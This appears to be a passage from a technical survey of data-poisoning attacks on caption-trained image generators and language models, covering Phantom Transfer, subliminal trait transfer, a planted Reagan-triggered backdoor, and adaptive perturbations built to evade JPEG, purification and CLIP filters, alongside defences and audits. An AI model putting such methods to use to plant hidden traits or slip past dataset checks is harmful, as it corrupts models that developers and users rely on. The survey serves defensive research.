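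Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and from the fully informed judge marginal. This seems wrong for paraphrasing, which cut the success rate by half or more for three of the four targets on GPT-4.1 Mini. It helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, lowering the rate from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 64% to 44% for Catholicism, though it lowered the rate for Stalin from 33% to 8%. Each rate is based on only about 50 answers, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. That may be why paraphrasing seems to have strengthened the attack for the United Kingdom. The defences did not reliably remove the poison, but paraphrasing captions would give a developer some protection.

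### Where Phantom Transfer fails

The strength of the attack is hard to predict. When the researchers trained three more students on Gemma-3's data, the success rate for Reagan was 96% on Qwen3-14B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and only 6% on Gemma-4-12B. For Catholicism, the rates were 12%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. The weakest result was for a newer model in the teacher's own line, further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on similar weights. GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, possibly because its safety training made it resist the role. In a wider test with 30 public figures, training made the student's responses more favourable to many of them, but not all, and larger students were more susceptible.

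The attack also needs a large share of the training data. In tests on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted took a fixed number of documents instead. An outsider who can only post pictures for a crawler would have little chance of slanting so many captions, but someone who controls the captioner could slant every caption it writes.

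The poison also had more effect when the requests were open-ended. With 5,000 poisoned answers to requests such as for a story, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its answers, but the figure stayed below 20% when the requests left less freedom. The picture limits what a captioner can write, but a 100-word description still leaves some choice of what to mention and how. Captions might therefore carry the poison less well than stories and better than sums. Draganov and colleagues tested only text, and their datasets consisted of short answers, whereas developers of image generators often want long captions.

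### How the attack differs from accidental transfer

A developer could accidentally pass on a trait by training a student model on the output of a teacher that has it. The signal in such data is probably specific to the base model that the teacher and student share. Blank and colleagues found that a vector taken from one model helped predict that model's own number sequences but was much less useful for predicting another model's. In Phantom Transfer, the attacker chooses the trait, instructs the teacher to express it subtly and removes the obvious traces.

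The poison probably reaches other model families because part of it lies in the meaning of the text. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn during early training to associate the same turns of phrase with a subject. Some of these associations are easy to see once pointed out. The informed judge removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a British term, and the paraphrasing model changed the term to "trash bags". Such associations need a variety of subjects to appear in. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that traits can pass between different models when the requests cover a broad range of topics.

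This makes Phantom Transfer more like slanted writing than a hidden code, though nobody knows exactly which features of the text carry the trait. In one puzzling test, the researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher model favour the target and didn't filter its answers. The answers expressed the preference openly, yet in most cases students trained on them named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time.

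The attack can also plant a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues had Gemma-3 rewrite the requests with a subtle slant towards Reagan and answer them with a slant towards Catholicism. They filtered out references to both and mixed the result with an equal amount of clean data. The students then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived paraphrasing and the informed judge. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan, worked much less well. Directly asking a finished model about its favourites exposed the ordinary attack but was much less effective at revealing the backdoor.

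## Checking images and captions before training

A statue captioned "cat" is easier to catch than the slanted but accurate text in Phantom Transfer, because the picture and the caption disagree. A dataset builder can look for that disagreement, or try to remove the alteration that caused it, at several points between the crawl and the training run. Wu and colleagues tested checks at most of these points. They used CogVLM as the captioner, Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the successor and the four pairs of subjects that were easiest to mislabel. They repeated the most important tests with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

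### Changing the picture before captioning

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so the easiest defence is to change them slightly. The builder compresses, blurs or adds random noise to a copy of each picture and sends the copy to the captioner. The builder then pairs the caption with the original, so the successor still trains on sharp pictures.

| Change to the copy | Mislabelling rate: basic attack, adaptive attack | Poison success rate: basic attack, adaptive attack |
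|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0%, 89% | 4%, 94% |
| Blur | 11%, 42% | 9%, 76% |
| Random noise | 26%, 63% | 58%, 86% |

A partial defence protects the successor model less than the drop in mislabelled images suggests. Adding noise left only 26% of the altered images mislabelled, or about 33 of the 125 planted for each subject, but these still spoiled 58% of the pictures the successor model generated.

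The adaptive attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x_r+\delta)),\ \phi(x_t)\big)-\lambda\,\text{sim}(x_r+\delta,\ C_t)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta|<\epsilon$$

As before, $x_r$ is the statue photograph, $x_t$ is the cat photograph and $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder. JPEG stands for a smooth approximation of the compression, which lets the attacker calculate how each pixel affects the compressed picture. The first term makes the statue match the cat after compression. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, raises the CLIP similarity between the altered statue and the cat's caption $C_t$, which matters for a later check. The attack also did much better against blur and noise, although the formula doesn't account for either.

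An attacker may not need to adapt to defences that alter the image. The images that Wu and colleagues computed on eight encoders for their black-box attack still fooled the captioner 83% of the time after blurring, 77% after JPEG compression and 70% after added noise. These rates are well above the 42% and 45% measured on the commercial services, so they probably apply to images that had already fooled a captioner. The researchers attribute the images' robustness to their optimisation method, which avoids solutions that a small change would break.

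### Redrawing the picture

DiffPure, a 2022 method, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. It cut the mislabelling rate on the adaptive images to 1.7%. But those images were designed to survive JPEG compression, and Wu and colleagues did not test any designed to survive purification.

Purification redraws the pictures with less detail, so captions written from them fit the originals less well. Average CLIP similarity fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would remove over a quarter of the dataset after purification. When the researchers fine-tuned an image generator on 12,500 clean images captioned after purification, a prompt for two small birds on rocks by the sea produced a picture without birds.

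Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one Nvidia TITAN RTX, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, purifying GPIC's 100 million images on a single TITAN RTX would take about 142 years, roughly 800 times the 1,500 H100 hours it took to caption them. An H100 is much faster than a TITAN RTX, but that explains only part of the difference.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, describe a quicker method called DiffCAP. DiffPure gives every picture the same amount of noise, while DiffCAP adds noise in small steps:

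$$x(t)=\sqrt{a(t)}\,x_{adv}+\sqrt{1-a(t)}\,z,\qquad \text{stop when } \cos\big(\phi(x(t+\tfrac{1}{T})),\ \phi(x(t))\big)\geq\tau$$

Here $x_{adv}$ is the altered picture, $z$ is random noise, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $a(t)$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so the noise gradually takes over. After each step, the software compares the picture's features with those of the previous version and stops once the two are similar enough. The idea is that the features keep shifting while noise is breaking up the perturbation and settle once the perturbation has lost its effect. A diffusion model then cleans up the result. To choose the threshold $\tau$, the researchers add noise to matched clean and altered pictures until the two groups behave alike.

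The DiffCAP paper also proves that adding enough noise to an altered picture restores its original label, provided the classifier can still label the clean picture correctly under the same noise. In tests on three VLMs, DiffCAP beat earlier defences at captioning and at answering questions about pictures. An attacker who knew the stopping rule might try to make features that stay steady under light noise, so that DiffCAP stopped too soon. The tests measured the VLMs' own answers, so it is unclear whether the captions would be detailed enough to train a generator.

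### Using several captioners

Nvidia captions the training images for its SANA generator with several VLMs and picks one caption per image at random, favouring those with high CLIP similarity. Wu and colleagues used the same method with their three open captioners. On clean data, the successor failed to show the requested subject about as often as an ordinary clean model did (10% of the time, compared with 9%).

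When the script always chose the caption with the highest similarity, the adaptive attack got 99% of its images mislabelled. The attack had raised the similarity between the altered statue and the cat's caption, so the script chose the false caption over a true one. The most random setting reduced the mislabelling rate to 38%, close to the one in three expected if the images fooled only one of the three captioners, but the poison success rate was still 60%.

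Choosing at random ignores disagreement between captioners. If one captioner writes "cat" and two write "statue", a script could discard the picture or send it to a person. Wu and colleagues did not test this rule, but their black-box results suggest that it could work. CogVLM mislabelled 19% of the images in those tests, so at most about a fifth of them could have fooled all three captioners. Most of that protection would come from CogVLM's unusual encoder, and a fourth captioner similar to LLaVA would add little.

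A company that sells captions could also try to spot attackers testing their images. Existing detectors look for thousands of similar queries, but this attack needs only about five per image, and the attacker can spread those over several accounts. Wu and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

### Scoring the finished pairs

After captioning, a builder can score each image-caption pair and delete the worst. Wu and colleagues compared four scoring methods and set each threshold to remove 5% of the clean pairs.

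A filter for image quality caught 6% of the poison, barely better than the 5% that deleting pairs at random would catch. It did no better on images with twice the usual perturbation. A filter that compared the wording with known good captions caught 1%, because the poisoned captions are well written even though they describe the image wrongly.

The third filter removed pairs with a high training loss and caught 45% of the false pairs. At that rate, about 69 of 125 false pairs would remain, and in the experiments that varied the number of false pairs, 50 were enough to spoil 82% of the pictures.

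The fourth removed pairs with low CLIP similarity between picture and caption, and it caught all of the poison. But it caught only 6% of the poison from the adaptive attack and 13% of the black-box images, even though the formula for the black-box images had no term for the filter.

The reason lies in how the score works:

$$\text{sim}(x,c)=\cos\big(\phi_{CLIP}(x),\ \psi_{CLIP}(c)\big)$$

$\phi_{CLIP}$ encodes the picture $x$ and $\psi_{CLIP}$ encodes the caption $c$. The filter uses only the encoder's features to represent the picture. If the altered picture of a statue has a cat's features in that encoder, the caption "cat" scores well and the true caption, "a marble statue", scores badly, so the filter would keep the poisoned caption and reject the correct one.

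The basic attack failed because the researchers had computed it on CogVLM's encoder alone, which left the statue's CLIP features mostly intact. The adaptive attack changed the features from both encoders. The black-box attack used eight CLIP-type encoders, including four of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which many builders use for filtering. Some captioners, such as LLaVA, have a CLIP encoder themselves, so an image that fools one of them probably also fools a CLIP filter. An encoder trained on different data with a different objective would be a more independent check. The builder could also keep the choice of encoder secret, whereas the adaptive test assumed that the attacker knew the defence and all its settings.

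A false-positive rate of 5% is also expensive at scale. Out of a billion clean pairs, it discards 50 million. Four such filters in a row would discard about 185 million if their errors were independent. Few of the discarded pairs would be poison. If poison makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and the filter catches a share $r$ of it with a false-positive rate $f$, the poisoned share of the discarded pairs is

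$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned and the filter caught all of them, a person looking through the discarded pairs would find about one poisoned pair in 500. If the filter caught only 6% of the poisoned pairs, that person would find about one in 8,300.

A developer who already discards most of a crawl may not mind losing another 5%, but Wu and colleagues expect the loss filter to remove new and unusual material in particular. If that included correctly captioned pictures of a rare subject, fewer clean examples would remain to outweigh any poison that got through.

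### A second model as checker

A builder can have another VLM compare a picture with its caption instead of computing a similarity score. VDC, a filter from 2024, and MFBD, a method from 2026, both use pretrained models to look for mismatches between the two. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested VDC and a CLIP similarity filter on 19 attack set-ups from earlier papers. The table shows the share of poison each filter removed in five of those set-ups, with averages for all 19.

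| Attack | CLIP similarity filter | VDC |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the picture, caption names the wrong subject | 97% | 98% |
| One chosen picture with captions for another subject | 100% | 32% |
| Shadowcast: altered pictures with plausible text | 0% | 14% |
| Fixed phrase added when a common object appears | 8% | 15% |
| TokenSwap: subject and object exchanged | 6% | 19% |
| Average for 19 set-ups | 37% | 47% |
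| Clean pairs removed, average | 5% | 23% |

The CLIP filter worked well on plainly wrong captions but did badly when the attacker had kept each pair plausible. VDC was less consistent, and at its false-positive rate it would reject 230 million of a billion clean pairs. None of the 19 attacks altered a picture to mislead a captioner. A checker that recognised the statue would probably reject the caption "cat", as in the first row, but the altered picture might fool the checker too.

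That risk is considerable even with the newest models, and it can grow as attacks improve. When Zhao and colleagues improved M-Attack, its success rate rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A checker chosen for its resistance therefore might not stay resistant.

Taking a majority vote among several checkers could work worse than using one. In *From Detection to Correction* (2025), five VLMs each judge whether a picture contains a backdoor trigger, and the software flags the picture if at least three say it does. The method needs no labelled examples, but it was developed for face recognition, and asking about unusual marks seems better suited to visible triggers than to faint noise. Suppose five checkers compared pictures with captions instead, and an altered picture of a statue had an independent 60% chance of fooling each one. It would fool a majority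 68% of the time. It would fool all five only 8% of the time, so discarding any pair that even one checker objected to would catch far more altered pictures, though it would also discard many good pairs. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because attackers design these images to work on many encoders at once.

### Sudden jumps in the text

Some detectors check only the text. Liang and colleagues looked for payloads inserted into unrelated answers by measuring how improbable each token was under a language model and averaging this over a short sliding window. An inserted sentence makes the average jump, and the detector flags any text where the jump exceeds a fixed threshold.

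With a window of three tokens, the detector caught 87% of payloads when they were placed at random, 46% when the attacker searched for good positions, and 29% when a language model also wrote linking sentences around the payload. It would also discard 13.6% of clean texts. A window of seven tokens lowered this false-positive rate to 4.8%, similar to that of Wu and colleagues' filters, but the detector then caught only 41%, 20% and 12% of payloads in the same three cases.

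These tests used answers from language models. The detector might also work on captions when a backdoored captioner has inserted a phrase, as Tran and Nguyen's word-by-word filter did. But neither the detector nor software that strips injected instructions would find anything wrong with a false caption such as "a tabby on a sofa", because only the picture shows that it is false.

### Comparing each pair with the rest of the dataset

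A pair that looks normal by itself may stand out among its neighbours. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied poisoned pairs in the training data of CLIP models and found that they lie in unusually empty regions of the model's feature space. One of their scores is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

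where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of the example $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A score well above 1 means that $q$ is more isolated than its neighbours are. The method can clean a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. The researchers also found a backdoor that nobody had planted in CC3M, a public dataset, and showed that a popular open model had learned it.

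In Li and colleagues' comparison, the same detector caught an average of only 7.4% of the poison, and only 4.8% for the patch trigger, the kind of attack it was meant for. The two papers' results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because the later test used 100,000 pairs from CC3M instead of the full set, which may have given the detector poorer features.

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own method, starts from the observation that a small amount of poison can only work if many examples push the model in the same direction. It measures six signs of this. One of them is how well a caption agrees with the captions of similar pictures:

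$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\big\langle e(y_i),\ e(y_j)\big\rangle$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of the ten pictures most similar to picture $i$, $y_i$ is the caption of picture $i$, and $e$ turns a caption into features. A picture of a statue captioned "cat" would score low, because the captions of similar pictures mention statues. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with its neighbours. TraceGuard ranks all pairs in five ways and looks for a group that comes near the top of several rankings. The size of that group determines how much TraceGuard deletes, so the builder doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned.

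Across the 19 set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. When models were trained on the remaining pairs, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 set-ups. But an attack called ToxicTextCLIP still worked 94% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison, compared with 93% before filtering. In a follow-up test, removing all the poison brought the rate below 2%, so the few poisoned examples that TraceGuard missed had kept the attack working.

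TraceGuard could also miss the altered statues, though nobody has tested this. It finds similar pictures with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the eight encoders in Wu and colleagues' black-box attack. If that encoder gives the altered statue a cat's features, the ten nearest pictures will show cats, and their captions will be consistent with the false one. A captioner also varies its wording from picture to picture, which leaves fewer repeated phrases to find.

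Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew how it works. For an attack called BadCLIP++, changing both the pictures and the wording cut the catch rate from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. An attack on image search kept its strength when it used two wordings instead of one. The catch rate fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%. Results for that attack varied widely between training runs.

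The amount of poison affects detection less predictably. In the main test, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ example, although the published removal rates imply that these made up only about 0.3% of the data. When the researchers drew new mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, TraceGuard caught none at any of the four poisoning rates they tried below 5%. Changing the encoder had an equally large effect. With one alternative CLIP model, TraceGuard caught 100% of the BadCLIP++ examples, and with another it caught 1%.

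TraceGuard also deletes data when there is no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean mixture of several sources, including 41% of the pairs from CC3M. A web crawl mixes many sources, and removing 20% of a billion clean pairs would discard 200 million. Extracting features and computing the first scores took 79 to 107 minutes for the largest dataset tested, which had about 590,000 pairs. This time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, so a billion would take about three to four months on the same hardware, not counting the selection stage.

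### Training that tolerates bad pairs

Earlier, researchers tried to make training itself resistant to poison. RoCLIP (2023) changes which images and captions go together during training, so the model is less likely to learn a false pair. Semantic Shield and SafeCLIP (both 2024) restrict the associations the model can learn. All three protect image-text matching models such as CLIP. They don't apply directly to image generators or captioners, though they could help protect the models builders use as filters.

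The older methods mostly did poorly when Li and colleagues retested them. RoCLIP cut the success rate of ToxicTextCLIP, against which TraceGuard had failed, by 93 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on clean data by 18 points, and by 59 in a test against another attack. SafeCLIP lowered clean accuracy by more than 50 points in four of six tests. At best, Semantic Shield cut an attack's success rate by 27 points while lowering clean accuracy by 24, and it made one attack 25 points more successful. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and they trained most of the models on only 100,000 pairs. The older methods might do better on the larger datasets they were meant for.

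## Auditing sources, samples and trained models

Filters miss some false captions, and a developer may not discover them until after training. How much of the damage the developer can undo depends partly on the records kept for each caption.

### Records of who captioned what

A useful record for the statue captioned "cat" would include the picture's web address, its download date, a hash of the picture (a fingerprint that reveals any later change), the exact version of the captioner, the prompt and the caption. Some captioners receive a shrunken copy of the picture or, as in Nucleus-Image's pipeline, the old web caption. The record should include these inputs too, because either could have caused the error.

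If a developer learns that one of several captioners carried a backdoor, such records let the developer find the captions it wrote and have another model replace them. At the speed Chandrasegaran and colleagues reached for GPIC, about 67,000 images per hour on one H100, recaptioning a million images would take about 15 hours. Without records, the developer would have to recaption the whole dataset. If an altered picture caused the error, the developer can use the records to find the account or domain that supplied it and examine everything else from that source. Recaptioning alone might not help then, since some altered pictures fool many captioners. It also doesn't repair models that have already trained on the batch, though the records would show which models those are.

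Government guidance recommends much of this. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises developers to log the path that data takes through a system in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and each lasting change to an item, such as cropping a picture, should become a new entry. Recaptioning is presumably such a change, so the original alt-text would stay in the ledger beside the caption that replaced it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the agencies recommend stopping the run and auditing the data.

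Their advice on web crawls is less useful for model-written captions. They suggest that a developer might trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. That could work for alt-text, but not for a caption that a VLM has just written, since it isn't on any website yet.

Records also can't show that a caption is true. If the altered statue image hasn't changed since the crawler fetched it, and the genuine release of the captioner wrote "cat", every hash and signature will be valid. The NSA guidance acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits. They help to establish where content came from, but not whether it is true.

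### Signed models and datasets

A digital signature adds the publisher's identity to a hash. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for a model's weights, settings and datasets. If someone edited a captioner and passed it off as the official release, the check would fail.

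A developer's signature would offer less protection to someone who downloads a compressed copy of the model. Compression changes the weights, so the official signature no longer applies, and a signature from whoever compressed the model only identifies that person. The developer's signature would also be valid on a captioner that an attacker had poisoned before the developer signed it.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google (2025) released the first stable version of an open signing library in April 2025 and named datasets as a future extension. The OMS format can already cover dataset files, but in June 2025 its developers were still planning to add a description of where training data came from.

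Signing individual captions is further off. Sharif writes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output with a signature that ties it to a model version and its training data. A developer who runs an open captioner can log the version directly, but one who buys captions from a commercial service has to trust the company's account of which model wrote them.

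In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its first guidance on a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of what a system contains. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the inventory should explain how developers produced each model's weights and document the identity and provenance of datasets. SecurityWeek quotes the agencies as saying that these elements "are not mandatory". An entry describing a whole dataset also wouldn't identify which captioner produced a particular caption, unless the developer kept more detailed records.

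NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) proposes security controls for provenance, the authenticity of components and the integrity of software and information. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans later volumes on generative AI and on AI developers, and aims to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still described the work as in development.

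### How many captions to read

Records are most useful once somebody suspects a batch. To find a problem that nobody suspects, people can read a random sample. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the dataset and $d$ the chance that a reviewer who sees a poisoned pair recognises it. Each pair then reveals the poison with probability $pd$, and a sample of $n$ pairs reveals nothing with probability $(1-pd)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one find, that probability must be 0.05:

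$$(1-pd)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pd)}\approx\frac{3}{pd}$$

The table gives the number of pairs to read. The size of the dataset doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Poisoned share | Reviewers recognise all of it | Half | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |
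| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 60,000 | about 300,000 | about 3 million |

One person could check 30,000 pairs in about 83 hours at ten seconds a pair, which most developers could manage. The required sample grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. When $d$ is zero, the equation has no solution, and even someone who read every caption in the dataset would find nothing. Subliminal learning comes close to this case because it gives a reviewer no false statement to recognise.

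If reviewers find no poisoned pairs in a sample, a developer can put an upper limit only on the product $pd$, where $p$ is the share of pairs that are poisoned and $d$ is the chance that reviewers recognise a poisoned pair. After reviewers check 30,000 pairs and find none poisoned, the developer can be 95% confident that $pd$ is below about 0.01%. But if reviewers recognise only one poisoned pair in ten, the poisoned share could still be 0.1%, or 100,000 pairs in a dataset of 100 million. A developer could estimate $d$ by mixing known poisoned pairs into the reviewers' work, although the estimate would apply only to the kinds of poison in the test.

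False alarms also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that people who saw only the pictures caught 42% of altered ones and flagged 2% of clean ones. At those rates, finding an altered picture in a dataset with 0.01% poison would take a sample of about 71,000. Reviewers would flag about 1,430 pictures, of which about three would be altered. Comparing the picture with its caption should work far better for the statue, because it clearly isn't a cat.

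Captioners make mistakes without any attacker, so one statue captioned "cat" is weak evidence of poisoning. Two would be more suspicious. To have a 95% chance of finding at least two poisoned pairs, auditors need to review about $4.7/(pd)$ pairs, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs that are poisoned and $d$ is the chance that a reviewer spots a poisoned pair. If 0.01% of pairs are poisoned and reviewers spot every one they see, that is about 47,000 pairs.

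Sampling only the captions that contain a particular word can be much more efficient. Extrapolation from the Nightshade experiments suggests that an attacker would need at least 1,400 false pairs to redefine "alien" for a generator trained on 600 million pairs. A random sample of the whole dataset would need about 1.3 million pairs to find one of them. But if the word is as rare as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 52,000 correct captions would contain it. The false pairs would then make up 2.6% of the captions containing "alien", and a sample of 114 of those captions would be enough to find one.

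The developer doesn't know which word the attacker chose, and checking 114 captions for each of 10,000 nouns would mean reading more than a million captions. Checking only the 100 subjects where an attack would do most harm, such as public figures and brands, would reduce that to 11,400. Sampling captions by the words they contain suits attacks that give a word a false meaning. It would miss a backdoored captioner that leaves out the word "cat", because the faulty captions wouldn't contain the word. To find those, the developer would have to sample pictures of cats.

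### Gradients that point to a known trait

Automatic screening can also miss data that makes a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. If nothing in the text looks wrong, a developer can still examine how a model responds to the data or how training on it changed the weights.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried the first approach on lists of numbers. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal and collected 30,000 lists from each. Some teachers received a written instruction. Others had a steering vector added to their internal state. The researchers then ran the original model, without any preference, on the lists and computed

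$$\bar g=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal{L}(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a list, $t$ is a position in it, $h$ is the model's internal state at one layer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's next-token prediction error. The gradient $\nabla_h\mathcal{L}$ measures how a small change in the internal state would affect that error. If a lion-loving teacher wrote the lists, the average gradient should align better with the steering vector for lions than with the one for owls.

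The gradients gave a clear signal in Gemma 2B when the teachers had been steered, and a weaker one in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave no useful signal in either model when the teachers had received a written instruction. This is a serious gap because Phantom Transfer, the attack that works across model families, uses instructed teachers.

The test also depends on having the right vector beforehand. The gradients were too weak to identify the animal from, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the hidden signals without the correct vectors. They report no false-alarm rate. The method takes little compute because it requires no training, so it might be useful for checking a short list of specific concerns.

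### Putting a hidden instruction into words

SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, doesn't need a list of suspects. It searches for the instruction that would make an ordinary model most likely to write the data. If a copy of that model wrote the data under an instruction $s^*$, the expected error under any other instruction $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathcal{L}(s^*)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

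where $p$ gives the model's probabilities for its answers to the request $x$. KL is never negative, so no instruction can fit better than the true one.

There are too many possible instructions to test them all, so SALVE starts with 128 vectors in place of the instruction. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, and SALVE adjusts them until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to repeat its instruction. The answer is often generic or garbled, so SALVE builds it up one sentence at a time and keeps the four versions that best predict the data.

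The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from copies of Qwen2.5-7B instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal. The method SALVE builds on did so in seven runs, and seven other search methods never did. When the researchers diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the dilution where the data began to affect student models. It also named animals from data that had little effect on those models, so a positive result doesn't mean that ordinary training would pass the trait on.

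SALVE had more difficulty with data from steered teachers. In roughly a third of those runs, its search evaluated a text that named the animal but selected another that fitted better. Gradient audits work best on steered teachers and SALVE on instructed ones, so a developer who doesn't know how an attacker biased the teacher would have reason to use both.

The most realistic test used real preference data. The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of answers that would make a model flatter its users, and another 25,000 that would make it malicious. Both sets affected models from several families. One language model used each text that SALVE recovered to predict five changes in behaviour, and another judged whether any prediction was right. For almost every model, at least one of three runs scored well. Single runs were less reliable, and one run on the flattery data produced only a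 friendly offer of a film. Text recovered from randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored close to zero, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

A run on the number lists took 2,500 training steps and scored 768 candidate texts on 256 examples each, a modest amount of compute next to training a captioner. The researchers did not test captions, but a captioner with a hidden instruction to praise one brand of drink would be a natural target for SALVE. However, SALVE tends to recover only a dataset's strongest effects. A captioner's usual length and style would explain far more of its text than occasional praise for a drink, so the recovered instruction might omit the brand.

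### Reading the change in the weights

Amjith and colleagues examine a model after training. Their weight lens needs the original model and the LoRA update that fine-tuning added to it, but not the training data. For every word $w$ in a list, it computes

$$s(w)=\sum_m\big\|\hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\big\|^2$$

where $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction in which the original model represents the word, and $\Delta W_m$ is the update to one weight matrix. A high score means that the update pushes the model's internal state strongly along that word's direction.

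They tried the weight lens on 30 of their Qwen3-VL-8B students, whose teachers favoured an animal or a colour. Out of 12,688 English words, it ranked the trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The misses were close, such as "kitten" for cats and "turquoise" for teal. When ranking just 30 animals or colours, the weight lens put the right one first for 25 students, while simply measuring how much more likely each answer had become did so for only five.

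Some word always ranks first, even for a model without a trait. To distinguish models with a trait from those without one, the researchers compared each word's score with its scores in ten students whose teachers had no preference. A threshold that caught 90% of 54 students with a trait flagged none of those ten. By the sampling formula, however, no false alarms in only ten tries is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

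Targets of hatred were harder to identify than targets of love. For 19 student models whose teachers hated owls, cats or crimson, the hated thing never appeared in the top ten, and negative words such as "coward" ranked highest. When the researchers scored phrases instead, the correct one, such as "hate owl", came first for 11 of the 19. If someone poisoned a model to disparage a politician, an auditor might therefore find the hostility more easily than its target.

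Scoring the words doesn't require running the student model, so the audit takes little compute. But each student was trained on narrow data with one planted preference. A captioner fine-tuned on millions of varied pictures would have changed in many legitimate ways, and nobody has shown that a hidden trait would still stand out among them. The method also can't examine an image generator trained from scratch, because there is no earlier version to subtract.

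### Comparing copies and searching for triggers

A developer can also compare a model's internal states before and after training. Hadley and Gultepe describe work by Minder and colleagues (2026) in which this comparison revealed behaviour planted by subliminal training. Their own results again depended on the teacher. The average difference pointed to words for the animal, such as "Cats", in students of steered teachers, but mostly to unrelated words in students of instructed teachers.

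An auditor can compare a captioner from a public hub with its official release. The Lazarus backdoor rewrites only a few neurons, so subtracting the official weights from an uncompressed copy should expose them immediately. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly and might hide such a small edit, although a rewritten neuron could still differ from the official version much more than its neighbours do.

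Trigger reconstruction searches for the backdoor's trigger without a clean copy. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give every picture the same label $y$:

$$\min_{M,\delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta),\ y\big)+\lambda\|M\|_1$$

The mask $M$ determines where the patch goes, $\delta$ is its content, and the last term penalises large patches. The search runs once for each label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor for that label.

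This is hard to apply to captioners because they have no fixed list of labels, so a developer would have to guess the attacker's word or phrase. Small patches can also control clean captioners, as Parekh's did with BLIP, so finding one would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor. A patch search also works poorly for a trigger such as a dog, which can appear anywhere in a picture and look many different ways. A simpler test for that kind of backdoor is to caption a few hundred pictures of each common object with both the suspect copy and the official release, and compare the words they use.
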